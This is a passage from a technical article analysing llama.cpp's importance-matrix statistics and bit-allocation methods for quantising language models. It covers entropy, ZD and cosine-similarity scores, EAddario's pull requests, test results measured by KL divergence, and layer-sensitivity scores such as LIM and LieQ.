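The threshold is also the same for every tensor, regardless of how large its activations usually are. The attn_output tensor in layer 0 of Llama-2-13B-chat has a mean score of 0.00009, nine times the current threshold, so a channel with a tenth of the mean score counts as inactive. In a tensor with a mean of 0.258, a channel with 1/20,000 of the mean score still counts as active.

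### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the sum is spread over the channels. The calculation divides each score by the sum and applies Shannon's formula to the resulting shares as if they were probabilities. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equal channels that would have the same entropy. This number is 4 for the even tensor and 1.05 for the lopsided one, whose largest channel accounts for 99.25% of the sum.

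The maximum entropy is log₂ N, so larger tensors can reach higher values. Dividing by this maximum gives the normalised entropy, which can be compared across tensors of different sizes. The doubling trick doesn't affect it, because multiplying every score by four leaves the shares unchanged. Rescaling individual channels by different factors would still change the normalised entropy.

Evenness matters for compression because weighting can help only when channels differ. Giving each channel its own grid spacing would save about 2.2 bits per weight at the same error for the lopsided tensor and nothing for the even one, according to Ordentlich and Polyanskiy's formula for uncorrelated channels at high precision. Σ(Act²) is 4 for both tensors, so it does not reflect this difference.

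llama.cpp's documentation suggests another use: that the two entropy columns can show how well a text "exercises" the model's capabilities. This is doubtful, since averaging over tokens removes most of the relevant information. Suppose a tensor has two channels, and on every token one has an activation of 1 while the other is at zero, each taking half the text. Both scores are 0.5 and the normalised entropy is 100%. It is also 100% if both channels have an activation of 0.71 on every token. Nor does the column reveal which capabilities a text leaves out. On Wikipedia text alone, 33 of the 40 ffn_down tensors in Llama-2-13B-chat have a normalised entropy above 95%.

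### ZD score

The ZD score is the share of channels whose importance score is more than one standard deviation above the tensor's mean. llama.cpp adapted it from *Layer-Wise Quantization*, a 2024 paper by Dumitru and colleagues, which defined it as the share of a layer's weights that are more than one standard deviation above their mean (a z-score greater than 1). Replacing all of a tensor's weights while keeping its inputs would therefore change the paper's score but not llama.cpp's. ubergarm, who publishes quantised models, noticed the discrepancy while testing the option.

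Importance scores are also distributed differently from weights. If weights follow a bell curve, about 16% of them lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. Importance scores can't be negative and often have a few very high values, so the share above that threshold tends to be much smaller.

A high ZD score does not mean that a tensor has extreme channels. One very large score can lower ZD, because it raises the standard deviation so much that few other channels can have z-scores above 1. In the Llama-2-13B-chat data, the lowest ZD score belongs to the ffn_down tensor of layer 3, where one channel holds 98% of the sum. With scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0, half the channels hold the entire sum, but their z-scores are exactly 1. ZD counts only z-scores above 1, so it is zero, the same as for the even tensor.

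### Cosine similarity

CosSim compares the pattern of squared activations entering a tensor with the pattern entering the same tensor one layer earlier. If S is a channel's total of squared activations before division by the token count, the value for layer ℓ is

$$\mathrm{CosSim}_\ell=\frac{\sum_i S_{\ell,i}\,S_{\ell-1,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i S_{\ell,i}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i S_{\ell-1,i}^2}}$$

For the two invented tensors, this is 4/(2 × 3.97), or 0.50. Dividing by a common token count would not change the result. But routed experts process different numbers of tokens, and those that process more have more weight in CosSim. The other columns weight every expert's average equally, so a single row of the table uses two different weightings.

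Because every total is a sum of squares, CosSim can't be negative. If a tensor's two input channels are always 1 and 1 in one layer and −1 and −1 in the next, the activation vectors have a cosine similarity of −1, but their squares are identical, so the table shows 1. llama.cpp's documentation warns that the figure could mislead in such cases.

For some tensors, the comparison has little meaning even apart from the signs. Channel 7 of attn_q is the same coordinate of the main vector in every layer. But channel 7 of ffn_down is neuron 7, which has no particular connection with neuron 7 of the next layer. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, would change CosSim for ffn_down without affecting the model's output. Reordering the attention heads would do the same for attn_output.

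The first layer has no predecessor, so the program leaves its CosSim at 0. A tensor also gets 0 if the previous layer has no tensor of the same name, which can happen in models that mix different kinds of layer. In both cases, the 0 does not indicate a large change.

CosSim also differs from the LIM score that compilade mentioned in the discussion, which compares a layer's input with its output. Cosine similarity can mislead even when the vectors are not squared. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that it is a poor proxy for the damage done by removing a layer.

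### Three rows from Llama-2-13B-chat

On 14 April 2025, ubergarm posted a full printout in the discussion of EAddario's request. ubergarm had run an 8-bit version of Llama-2-13B-chat on the Wikitext test set, in 655 chunks of 512 tokens (335,360 tokens in total). The rows below are for three tensors in layer 30. That version of the program printed ZD in parts per thousand and had no CosSim column.

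| | attn_q | ffn_gate | ffn_down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ(Act²) | 1,321.16 | 678.07 | 237.44 |
| Min | 0.0000 | 0.0041 | 0.0079 |
| Max | 22.1645 | 0.5778 | 0.5803 |
| μ | 0.2580 | 0.1324 | 0.0172 |
| σ | 0.5248 | 0.0203 | 0.0149 |
| % Active | 99.98% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| N | 5,120 | 5,120 | 13,824 |
| Entropy | 11.8988 | 12.3097 | 13.5080 |
| E (norm) | 96.57% | 99.90% | 98.20% |
| ZD (per thousand) | 5.4688 | 47.6562 | 50.7812 |

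The attn_q column describes the 5,120 coordinates, or channels, of the normalised main vector. Their mean score of 0.258 corresponds to a typical activation of about 0.5. The highest score is 86 times the mean but accounts for only 1.7% of the sum. All but one of the channels are active. A ZD of 5.4688 per thousand means that 28 channels have scores above 0.783, which is one standard deviation above the mean. The entropy is the same as for about 3,800 channels with equal scores.

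The sum of 1,321 depends heavily on the learned normalisation weights. Normalisation gives each token's coordinates a mean square of 1, so if all the weights were 1, the sum would be 5,120 in every layer, on any text. The sum differs from 5,120 because of the sizes of the weights and which of them multiply the larger coordinates. So a higher attn_q sum in one layer than in another is not evidence that the main vector has grown.

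In ffn_gate the scores are much closer together. Their standard deviation is only 0.020, so a score of 0.153 is enough for a channel to count towards ZD, and 244 channels reach it. That is almost nine times as many as in attn_q, even though ffn_gate's channels are much less extreme and its entropy is within 0.1% of the maximum.

The mean score in ffn_down is 0.017, and the highest-scoring neuron has a score 34 times as high, at 0.58. That score could come from an activation of 0.76 on every token or from one activation of 441 and zeros everywhere else, and the row would be the same in both cases. ffn_down has the highest raw entropy of the three tensors, but only because it has more channels. Scores are more even in ffn_gate, as measured by normalised entropy.

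The attn_q, attn_k and attn_v tensors in a layer share the same input, so their rows have identical statistics. The same is true of ffn_gate and ffn_up. Three high-scoring tensors in the printout may therefore represent only one measured vector. For example, in ubergarm's copy of the printout, which ranked all the tensors together by Σ(Act²), the first three rows are the attn_q, attn_v and attn_k of layer 30.

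The means and standard deviations also show how high CosSim can be without any relation between the layers. If the scores in two layers vary independently from channel to channel, their expected cosine similarity is approximately

$$\frac{\mu_1\,\mu_2}{\sqrt{(\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2)(\mu_2^2+\sigma_2^2)}}$$

With ubergarm's figures for layers 30 and 31, this gives 0.98 for ffn_gate and 0.52 for ffn_down. Two unrelated patterns with ffn_gate's means and standard deviations would have a CosSim of 0.98, so a value that high would not be evidence that the patterns nearly match.

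### Averages per layer

Below the main table, the current program prints three figures for each layer: averages of Σ(Act²), ZD and CosSim over the layer's tensors, weighted by N. For Σ(Act²) the formula is

$$\frac{\sum_t N_t\,\Sigma_t}{\sum_t N_t}$$

where t runs over the tensors and Σ_t is a tensor's Σ(Act²). Each sum already grows with the number of channels, and the weighting counts that number again.

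The formula also counts shared inputs repeatedly. The version ubergarm used did not print averages per layer, but the posted rows are enough to calculate one for layer 30. The weighted average of its seven tensors is 691, and would be 472 if each distinct input vector counted only once. Most of the difference comes from attn_q, attn_k and attn_v, whose common sum of 1,321 is counted three times.

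For ZD, the weighted average is the share of all channels in the layer that exceed their own tensor's threshold, again including repeated inputs. The layer average for CosSim includes any zeros from tensors without a predecessor, which can make a layer look less similar to the previous one than it is.

### Storing plain averages

Many of these problems arise because the file contains only squared activations. In late July 2025, soon after llama.cpp accepted the option, EAddario (2025) opened a second pull request, *imatrix* (#14891), which proposed also recording the sums of the unsquared activations.

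For the first version, EAddario chose the distance between the average activations of neighbouring layers because it was easy to implement. EAddario also considered two alternatives that would have come closer to measuring influence. One would convert the main vector into token probabilities at intermediate layers and measure how much each layer reduces the KL divergence from the final probabilities. The other would calculate each layer's exact contribution to the final token scores.

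According to the documentation that accompanies the proposal in a copy of llama.cpp, a user would add the option --activation-statistics when creating the matrix. This doubles the size of the file. The statistics program can then replace Σ(Act²) with the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors:

$$a=\sqrt{\sum_i \big(m_{\ell,i}-m_{\ell-1,i}\big)^2}$$

Here m is a channel's plain average, with its sign. CosSim also uses these averages in the new mode and can be negative. The program replaces raw entropy with a Euclidean-Cosine Score, which combines the distance a with the cosine similarity b:

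$$\mathrm{ECS}=K\,e^{-0.01a}\,|b|^{10}$$

A higher score means the tensor's average input has changed less since the previous layer. The documentation gives no value for K, but K only scales the scores and doesn't affect their ranking.

The tenth power makes the score very sensitive to small changes in b near 1. At zero distance, the score is 0.35K for b = 0.9 and 0.90K for b = 0.99. At a distance of 10, the exponential factor lowers these to 0.32K and 0.82K. The distance would have to change by about 95 to affect the score as much as changing b from 0.9 to 0.99. How often distances differ that much depends on the size of a model's activations, but the constant 0.01 is the same for every model.

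The absolute value brings back a problem that the signed averages were meant to solve. Suppose a tensor's average input is (1, 0) in one layer and (−1, 0) in the next. Then b is −1 and a is 2, and the score is 0.98K. The two layers are almost identical by this measure, although their average inputs point in opposite directions.

Positive and negative values also cancel in a plain average. A channel that alternates between 3 and −3 has a mean square of 9, but its average is 0, so it contributes nothing to the distance or the cosine similarity. Neurons in gated models can take large values of either sign, so this cancellation may be common in ffn_down. With both sums in the file, a program can detect such a channel from its variance, which is the mean square minus the squared average.

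The proposal also changes two older definitions. ZD also counts channels more than one standard deviation below the mean, which raises its upper limit from just under 50% to just under 100%. The program calculates layer figures from a single list of all the tensors' values instead of averaging the tensors' results. If the list includes all seven tensors, the Σ(Act²) of layer 30 in Llama-2-13B-chat is 5,608 instead of 691. Layer figures from the two versions are not comparable.

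### Singular values instead of distances

In the discussion of the new request, jukofyork argued that the distance leaves out the most interesting part of what a layer does. It measures how far a vector moves, but not whether the movements of different tokens' vectors are related. jukofyork's alternative uses the vectors entering and leaving the layer for each token to calculate a square matrix of how each input coordinate varies with each output coordinate. A singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value.

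One layer might have singular values of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another might have 4, 0, 0 and 0. The squares sum to 16 for both, but the first layer acts in four independent directions and the second in only one. jukofyork expected layers with more equal singular values to be more important. The singular value decomposition can also separate stretching from rotation. jukofyork suspected that most current quantisation types preserve stretching well and rotation less well.

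jukofyork's own experiments do not fit this expectation neatly. In decompositions of the weights alone, the early and final tensors tended to have less flat singular values than those in the middle. Yet these are tensors to which llama.cpp's mixes give extra bits. Either their importance has another source, or the picture changes once activations enter the calculation, which jukofyork thought worth investigating.

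The method would take much more storage than the current statistics. Llama-2-13B's main vector has 5,120 coordinates, so each layer would need an array of 26 million numbers. llama.cpp also lacked the linear-algebra routines to decompose that array. EAddario decided to keep the distance and add the variance.

By March 2026, request 14891 had 149 commits and was still open. One reviewer was broadly satisfied, but another questioned why the file should store statistics that a program can recalculate from the two sums. EAddario wanted to reuse them in llama.cpp's request 15550, also open at the time, which automatically chooses a precision for each tensor. The reviewer replied that the program would identify each statistic only by its position in a list, so a later change to the list could make existing files unreadable. EAddario agreed and promised to look for a better way to store them.

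## Does giving more bits to high-scoring tensors help?

In llama.cpp, importance scores affect only the choice of scales, and mixes such as Q4_K_M allocate bits to tensors by fixed rules. EAddario hoped to improve on such rules by giving more bits to the tensors with the largest Σ(Act²). A test in April 2025 gave this idea some support, although the result may be due more to the depth of the chosen layers than to their scores. EAddario's later method estimates how much error each tensor would have at each precision. It usually helps at two to three bits per weight, but it has ruined some models.

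### Half the tensors at higher precision

EAddario ran the April 2025 test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with about 7.6 billion weights. EAddario made two mixed files for each of twelve quantisation types. One file stored the half of the tensors with the largest Σ(Act²) at higher precision, and the other stored the half with the smallest at higher precision. The table gives the results for four of the types.

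| Type | KL, high-scoring half favoured | KL, low-scoring half favoured | Perplexity, high-scoring half favoured | Perplexity, low-scoring half favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ3_M | 0.2297 | 0.2496 | 28.74 | 28.72 |
| Q3_K_M | 0.1943 | 0.2143 | 24.97 | 25.21 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.0540 | 0.0652 | 23.13 | 23.28 |
| Q5_K_M | 0.0136 | 0.0158 | 22.73 | 22.90 |

For all twelve types, KL divergence was 8% to 17% lower when the high-scoring half received more bits. These gaps are many times larger than the printed uncertainties, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them. Perplexity was lower for nine types and very slightly higher for IQ3_M, Q6_K and Q8_0, but it is a poor guide to quantisation damage here. The Q5_K_M file in the table has a lower perplexity than the corresponding Q8_0 file (22.73 against 22.84), although its KL divergence is eight times as high.

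EAddario's mixed Q4_K_M file was 4.18 GB, compared with 4.68 GB for a plain one, so the tensors outside the favoured half must have had less precision than Q4_K_M normally gives them. EAddario reported that perplexity rose by 0.35%, but the listed increase from 22.94 to 23.13 is 0.8%. KL divergence doubled, from 0.0269 to 0.0540.

Removing the same number of bits evenly across the tensors would probably also have roughly doubled the KL divergence. Saving 0.5 GB on 7.6 billion weights removes about half a bit per weight, which roughly doubles the squared rounding error, and KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to squared error when changes are small. This rough calculation gives no sign that the scores identified tensors that could lose precision with little effect on the model's output.

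### Depth, tensor type and file size

The test shows that favouring the high-scoring half is better than favouring the low-scoring half. To show that the score itself was useful, EAddario would also have needed to try two other halves, one chosen at random and one chosen by depth.

Depth matters because the scores tend to rise through the model. In the Llama-2-13B-chat printout that ubergarm posted under EAddario's request, nineteen of the twenty attn_q tensors with the largest sums are in the last twenty layers. The count is also nineteen for ffn_down, and it is twenty for ffn_gate. If DeepSeek's model follows a similar pattern, EAddario mostly compared later layers with earlier ones. Giving more bits to the second half of the model might then have worked just as well, without any calibration text.

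The score also conflicts with llama.cpp's rule for the first layers. In a 40-layer model, Q4_K_M gives extra bits to the ffn_down tensors of layers 0 to 4. In ubergarm's printout, four of those five tensors have the lowest sums of any ffn_down tensor, while layer 3's has the third highest. EAddario's comparison doesn't show which rule works better for these tensors.

If the ranking covered all tensor types together, which reviewers had already argued was unsound, the two files would differ in which types get more bits as well as in which layers do. In Llama-2-13B-chat, for example, such a ranking puts no attn_output tensor in the top half. The files could also differ in size, because some tensors are much larger than others. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an ffn_down tensor has 68 million weights and an attn_k tensor has 1.8 million. Two halves with equal numbers of tensors can therefore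 contain very different numbers of weights, and the better file may simply have had more bits. Ranking each type separately would avoid this problem, because tensors of one type are all the same size, but it would not settle the question of depth.

### Estimating each tensor's error

In the discussion of the statistics, compilade suggested quantising each tensor at several bit widths and comparing the errors. EAddario (2025) implemented a version of this in pull request 15550, opened on 24 August 2025. The user specifies a file size or an average number of bits per weight, and the program looks for the mix of precisions with the smallest total error within that limit. Another developer compared it to variable-bitrate video, which uses more data for detailed scenes than for still ones.

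According to llama.cpp's page for the request, the current version works as follows:

1. It takes a sample of rows from each tensor, quantises them in up to 15 formats, and converts them back to ordinary numbers to find the rounding errors. It squares these errors and weights them by the importance matrix. It also estimates how far the errors shift the tensor's output in a consistent direction, for which it needs the plain activation averages from pull request 14891.
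2. For each tensor, it discards formats that take more space without reducing the error enough to justify it.
3. It sets a price per bit, μ, and picks the format with the lowest value of error + μ × size for each tensor.
4. If the resulting file is too large, it raises the price, and if the file is too small, it lowers it. It repeats this until the size matches the target.

Suppose a model has three tensors, each with a million weights, and the file is limited to 12 million bits, an average of 4 per weight. The weighted errors below fall by a factor of four with each extra bit per weight.

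| Tensor | Σ(Act²) | Error at 3 bits | Error at 4 bits | Error at 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| B | 400 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Tensor C has the largest activations but the smallest error. This can happen if its weights are small, because the distance between neighbouring grid values is then small too. At 4 bits, its mean squared rounding error might be 0.001, against 0.16 for tensor A. The weighted errors would then be 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 for C and 100 × 0.16 = 16 for A.

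With a penalty of μ = 2 per million bits, the best choice is 5 bits for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, which takes 14 million bits and exceeds the budget of 12 million. At μ = 20, the best choice is 4, 3 and 3, which leaves 2 million bits unused. At μ = 6, the best choice is 5 bits for A (4 + 6 × 5 = 34, against 40 at 4 bits), 4 for B and 3 for C. This uses exactly 12 million bits, and the total error is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

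Giving every tensor 4 bits would produce a total error of 21. Allocating bits by Σ(Act²), with 5 for C, 4 for B and 3 for A, would raise it to 68.25. In this example, allocating by score is much worse than ignoring the scores, because Σ(Act²) contains no information about the weights.

The first version of the request used a simpler search that started with the smallest format for every tensor and repeatedly made the upgrade that reduced the error most per added bit. In the example, this search gives the same mix of formats.

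Both versions add up errors from different tensors as if they were equally harmful, which the error formula for a single tensor does not justify. By default, the routine also prioritises some tensors, including attn_output and ffn_down, but an option turns this off. Prioritising attn_output is hard to reconcile with a ranking by Σ(Act²), since those tensors have some of the smallest sums in Llama-2-13B-chat. EAddario knows of no practical way to predict whether the priorities will help a given model, and suggests that users may need to try the routine with and without them.

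### Results at matched sizes

EAddario tested the method on 22 models from eleven families, at six sizes each. Every comparison paired a standard llama.cpp mix with an automatically chosen one of almost exactly the same size. Differences in file size therefore can't explain the results, though they might explain those of the April 2025 test. The table shows some of the results in the default mode.

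| Model | Standard mix | Bits per weight | KL, standard | KL, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IQ2_M | 2.93 | 0.658 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3 8B | Q5_K_M | 5.71 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Q4_K_M | 4.96 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | IQ2_M | 2.63 | 0.452 | 0.674 |

EAddario judged the winner of each comparison by how closely the quantised model's log-perplexity correlated with the original's. By EAddario's count, the automatic mix won 96 of the 132 comparisons, the standard mix won 25, 10 were tied, and one gave no valid result.

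This count is somewhat too favourable. For Nvidia's Nemotron models, the table repeats the same measurements for files of different sizes. In five other comparisons, EAddario credits the automatic mix with a win although the standard mix has the higher printed correlation. The count also takes the better of the two modes, which gives the method two chances to win. With the default mode alone, and without the Nemotron models, the automatic mix wins 70 of 120 comparisons and loses 36, based on the printed figures.

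Most of the benefit comes at low precision. By the same count, the automatic mix won 31 of 40 comparisons at the two smallest sizes, IQ2_M and IQ1_M, but only 12 of 40 at the two largest, Q5_K_M and Q6_K. At five or six bits, a standard file is already very close to the original, which leaves little room for improvement.

The worst failures also occur at low precision. At about two bits per weight, the automatic mix raised perplexity from 29 to 1,501 for mamba-2.8b, a model without attention layers, and from 39 to 721 for granite-4.0-h-tiny. EAddario acknowledges that the estimated errors are only a proxy for quality, because errors in different layers affect one another. Two mixes with the same total error can therefore perform very differently.

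In an early description of the tests, the command that measures quality reads calibration_dataset.txt. If EAddario also used this text to create the importance matrix, the results may overstate how well the chosen precisions suit other text. The standard mixes used the same matrix only to set scales, whereas the new method also used it to divide up the bits.

The request was still open in March 2026, with 234 commits. The method makes quantisation five to ten times slower, though it can save its error estimates and reuse them for files of other sizes.

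### Measuring the damage directly

In April 2025, jukofyork recommended measuring the damage more directly, by changing the precision of one tensor or layer at a time and recording the change in a metric such as KL divergence. This takes far more computation than estimating errors within each tensor, but it accounts for how the rest of the model affects the error.

A program published in 2026 follows much the same plan. According to *LookAtMyQuant* (2026), a Korean article about it, the program compresses each piece of a model separately, measures the KL divergence from the original, and then picks the formats that minimise the sum of these measurements for a given file size. On Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a 3.39 GB file that used only llama.cpp's formats had a KL divergence of 0.012, against 0.160 for a Q4_K_M file of the same size. In *lookatmyquant*, the developer, ShinMegamiBoson, advertises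 this as a twelvefold reduction.

The gain may be unusually large because the standard mix suits this model badly. Its KL divergence of 0.160 is about five times that of Llama 3 8B as Q4_K_M. ShinMegamiBoson found that storing a single matrix of 400,000 weights at 3 bits did about as much damage as compressing the last twenty layers. A rule based on tensor type and layer position can easily miss such a matrix. The program measures the damage from each piece separately and adds it up, so it too does not account for how errors combine.

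AtomicChat, which develops an app for running models locally, reports a smaller gain for Qwen3.8 27B. Its own file, which sets the precision of each tensor separately, had a KL divergence of 0.0325, compared with 0.0484 for a Q3_K_M file of the same size (13.8 GB) from Unsloth, another publisher of quantised models. Unsloth's 2-bit files were slightly better below 11 GB, and the choice of publisher made no measurable difference above 25 GB.

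### Quantising with and without an importance matrix

The importance matrix may be useful for setting scales even if its sums are a poor guide to allocating bits. In all twenty comparisons from January 2024, using it reduced the increase in perplexity caused by quantisation. But its effect on the tasks people use models for can be small.

In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) tested this with small medical models designed for phones and laptops. Stored as Q8_0, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70.33 over medical benchmarks with a matrix and 70.25 without one. Rounding error at 8 bits is so small that a better scale can hardly matter. Stored as Q4_K_M, this model and a 1.7-billion-parameter one both scored within one point of their 16-bit originals, so rounding did little damage there either.

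A larger effect is plausible at lower precision, where quantisation does more damage. Kurt quantised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a matrix and found that the smallest 3-bit mix, Q3_K_S, lowered its score on the mathematics problems in GSM8K from 77.6 to 68.3. The same file lost less than a point on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. An evaluation of the matrix on HellaSwag alone could therefore find no benefit simply because quantisation had barely lowered the score. The unmodified program requires a matrix for the very smallest types, so it cannot be used to compare them with and without one.

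### The choice of calibration text

An importance matrix made from English prose could protect English at the expense of other languages. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. They took the mostly English text that bartowski uses for importance matrices, removed the parts in other languages, and had GPT-4o translate the rest into Norwegian. They also made a version in Malayalam, which is unrelated to English or Norwegian. They used each of the three resulting matrices to quantise the model to Q4_K_S, Q3_K_S and Q2_K_S, which reduced it from 131 GB to between 23 and 38 GB.

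They then gave all nine models questions from MixEval, a collection of existing benchmarks, in English and Norwegian. The Norwegian matrix did not significantly improve the answers in Norwegian, and the Malayalam matrix did not significantly harm either language. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest p-value was 0.24. On free-form questions in English, the Q2_K_S models with Norwegian and Malayalam matrices differed from the one with the English matrix at the 0.05 level, but not after correcting for multiple comparisons.

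This is good evidence against a large effect. However, with 2,000 questions and about 80% correct answers, random variation can change a score by nearly two percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The translated texts also cover the same topics as the original, so the comparison isolates language and does not show what happens when the subject changes, for example from conversation to programming. Borgersen and Goodwin also acknowledge that they had no native speakers to judge how natural the Norwegian sounded. In earlier research they cite, human judges found more damage from quantisation than automatic benchmarks detected.

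*Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) describes a design that could separate these influences for GPTQ and AWQ. It keeps the total number of tokens fixed while changing the language, and adds versions with extra code or mathematics. The paper interprets earlier research as showing that the kind of text matters far more than the quantity, once there is a moderate amount.

Publishers of quantised models increasingly calibrate on the kind of work they expect the model to do. In November 2026, Nari Labs released versions of Qwen3.8-27B at 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 bits per weight, using a method called NariQ. According to *Nari Labs, 에이전트 세션으로 보정한 3비트 이하 양자화 NariQ 공개* (2026), a Korean article on the release, most earlier files at 3 bits or fewer did almost as well as the original model on short problems but much worse on tasks requiring more than a hundred tool calls. Nari Labs calibrated on tokens that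 the full-precision model had written during real coding sessions, instead of the usual short web texts.

The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit versions matched the original within the margin of error on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, two tests of long tasks. The 2.0-bit version scored 7.3 points lower on DeepSWE and 11.7 points lower on AIME, a mathematics competition. Nari Labs also changed how it divides bits between parts of the model, using an estimate of the loss from each part, so the results show that the whole method works well but not how much of the improvement comes from the coding sessions.

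The same problem affects Unsloth's Dynamic 3.0 files. Unsloth chose new calibration text for programming, chat and several languages, and changed its selection of layers at the same time. Its 300 test examples are not in the calibration text, and include programming tasks, mathematics and passages in non-Latin scripts. For each example, the original and quantised models both write 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable token, and Unsloth compares the results. This comparison can show whether a small early difference leads the two models to write different text, which an average over single predictions may not show.

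The clearest sign of harm from a narrow choice of text comes from ShinMegamiBoson's 7.2 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B. ShinMegamiBoson fitted it to English, code and mathematics. *LookAtMyQuant* reports that, according to the model card, this version differs more from the original in other languages than an ordinary GGUF file of the same size. Borgersen and Goodwin found no such harm, but their files had more bits per weight than ShinMegamiBoson's, which has only about two. llama.cpp also used their calibration text only to adjust scales, whereas measurements on ShinMegamiBoson's chosen text also determined how bits were divided among parts of the model.

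## Which layer scores predict the damage from quantising a layer?

Directly measuring the damage from quantising each layer takes a lot of computation, so researchers have proposed scores that are faster to compute and rank layers by their weights, their activations or the gradient of the loss. None of these scores has been best on every model, and two research groups have used the same score with one taking a high value to predict more damage and the other less. Measurements taken inside a partly quantised model have mostly predicted the damage better, because the harm from rounding one layer depends on the rounding errors in the others.

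### Change between a layer's input and output

Dumitru, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Quantization*, proposed a score called layer input modification (LIM). It is the negative cosine similarity between the main vector x that enters a layer and the main vector y that leaves it:

$$\mathrm{LIM}=-\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

A layer that does not change the direction of its input vector has the minimum LIM, −1. The idea is that such a layer does little, so it can lose precision safely.

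Each layer adds its output to the main vector, so LIM depends on how large the addition is relative to the layer's input. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to its input. If the input also has length 1, LIM is −0.71, but if the input has length 10, LIM is −0.995. The main vector usually grows as it passes through the model, so later layers tend to score lower even when they add just as much. LIM is also the same whether a layer will be quantised to 2 bits or 8, because its calculation doesn't involve rounding.

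*LSAQ* (2024) replaces the angle between the vectors with a comparison of predicted tokens. It uses the model's output tensor to convert both x and y into token probabilities, and takes the k most probable tokens from each. If A and B are the two sets, the score is

$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If k = 5 and the sets share three tokens, they contain seven distinct tokens in total, so the score is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. The score gives weight to changes that could affect the next token, but it can miss a change that matters only because a later layer uses it, such as a change to information that attention will move to another position.

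### Extreme weights and concentrated directions

The second score from Dumitru and colleagues is the original ZD (z-score distribution), the share of a layer's weights more than one standard deviation above the mean. It needs no calibration text.

It is unclear which layers should get more bits under this score. The paper's abstract favours layers with a low share, but the main text describes layers with a high share as more important. Arithmetic supports the abstract, because a low share is a sign of extreme weights, which make a block's scale coarser. The share is 21% for weights spread evenly over a range, 16% for a bell curve, and 12% for a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values.

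LieQ, a method from 2025, looks at how many directions a layer's activations occupy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outliers*, describe the calculation. LieQ multiplies the same inputs by a trained tensor and by an untrained one, and finds the singular values of each result. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives shares p_k, from which it calculates

$$c=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

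Here c is the effective number of directions in a tensor. The layer's score is the relative fall in c from the untrained tensor to the trained one, averaged over the layer's tensors. If the untrained tensor has singular values of 2, 2, 2 and 2 and the trained one has 4, 4, 0 and 0, c falls from 4 to 2 and the score is 0.5. A high score is taken to mean that training has packed the layer's information into a few directions, which makes the layer hard to replace. jukofyork expected the reverse, but for a different matrix.

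### Gradients and measured loss

LLM-MQ, from 2023, is the only one of these scores that combines the rounding errors with their effect on the model's predictions. With g_i for the gradient of the loss with respect to weight w_i, and ŵ_i for the rounded weight, it is

$$\Big|\sum_i g_i\,(w_i-\hat w_i)\Big|$$

LLM-MQ uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss, to make a straight-line estimate of how far the loss will move. Optimal Brain Damage left out this linear term. If the loss is (w − 1)² and w is 1, the slope is zero and LLM-MQ predicts no damage from any rounding error, but an error of 0.2 raises the loss by 0.04. A real model is never exactly at a minimum on the calibration text, but the small remaining slope may still have little to do with the damage from a large error.

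Quantising one layer at a time and measuring the loss avoids estimating the damage, but the result applies only when every other layer keeps its original precision.

### The first tests of LIM and ZD

Dumitru and colleagues started with every layer at 4 bits and moved the layers to 2 bits one by one, lowest-ranked first. They used Quanto, a quantisation library that rounds each weight to the nearest grid value. They calculated LIM by running 50 books from before 1919 through each model. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, from the version of the paper published as *Variable Layerwise Quantization* (Dumitru, Yadav and colleagues, 2025).

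| Model | Layers at 2 bits | All layers at 4 bits | LIM order | ZD order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 of 32 | 62.7 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 of 40 | 67.6 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 of 32 | 69.2 | 60.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 5 of 28 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 59.7 |

LIM did better on average. It led by 19 points on Mistral-7B but trailed by 14 on Qwen2-7B. With GPTQ, a more accurate quantiser, these gaps shrank to 5 and 4 points. A poor ranking evidently does more harm when the quantiser is less accurate.

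Quantising layers in either order worked better than quantising them in random order. According to Dumitru and colleagues, models stayed close to their original accuracy until 25–50% of the layers were quantised to 2 bits, compared with 5–10% when layers were quantised in no particular order. Reversing the LIM order gave much worse results than following it.

The experiment lacks an order based on depth alone, and LIM's ranking comes close to that order in Llama-2-13B. With the last six layers left out, every layer is within three places of its position by depth, with the earliest ranked highest. The last six rise from 36th place for layer 35 to third for layer 40. Dumitru and colleagues found similar patterns in four models, and suggest that a ready-made order could work for many others.

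They also tried raising the highest-ranked layers of Llama-2-7B to 8 bits, lowering two of the lowest-ranked layers to 2 bits for each one raised, to keep the average at 4. Every such mix did worse than using 4 bits for all layers. This could happen even if the ranking is right. If each extra bit cuts a layer's squared error to a quarter, going from 4 bits to 2 adds 15 times the layer's 4-bit error, while going from 4 to 8 can remove at most the 4-bit error itself. The exchange therefore helps only if the raised layer is about 30 times as sensitive as each of the two lowered ones.

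### ubergarm's comparison with llama.cpp

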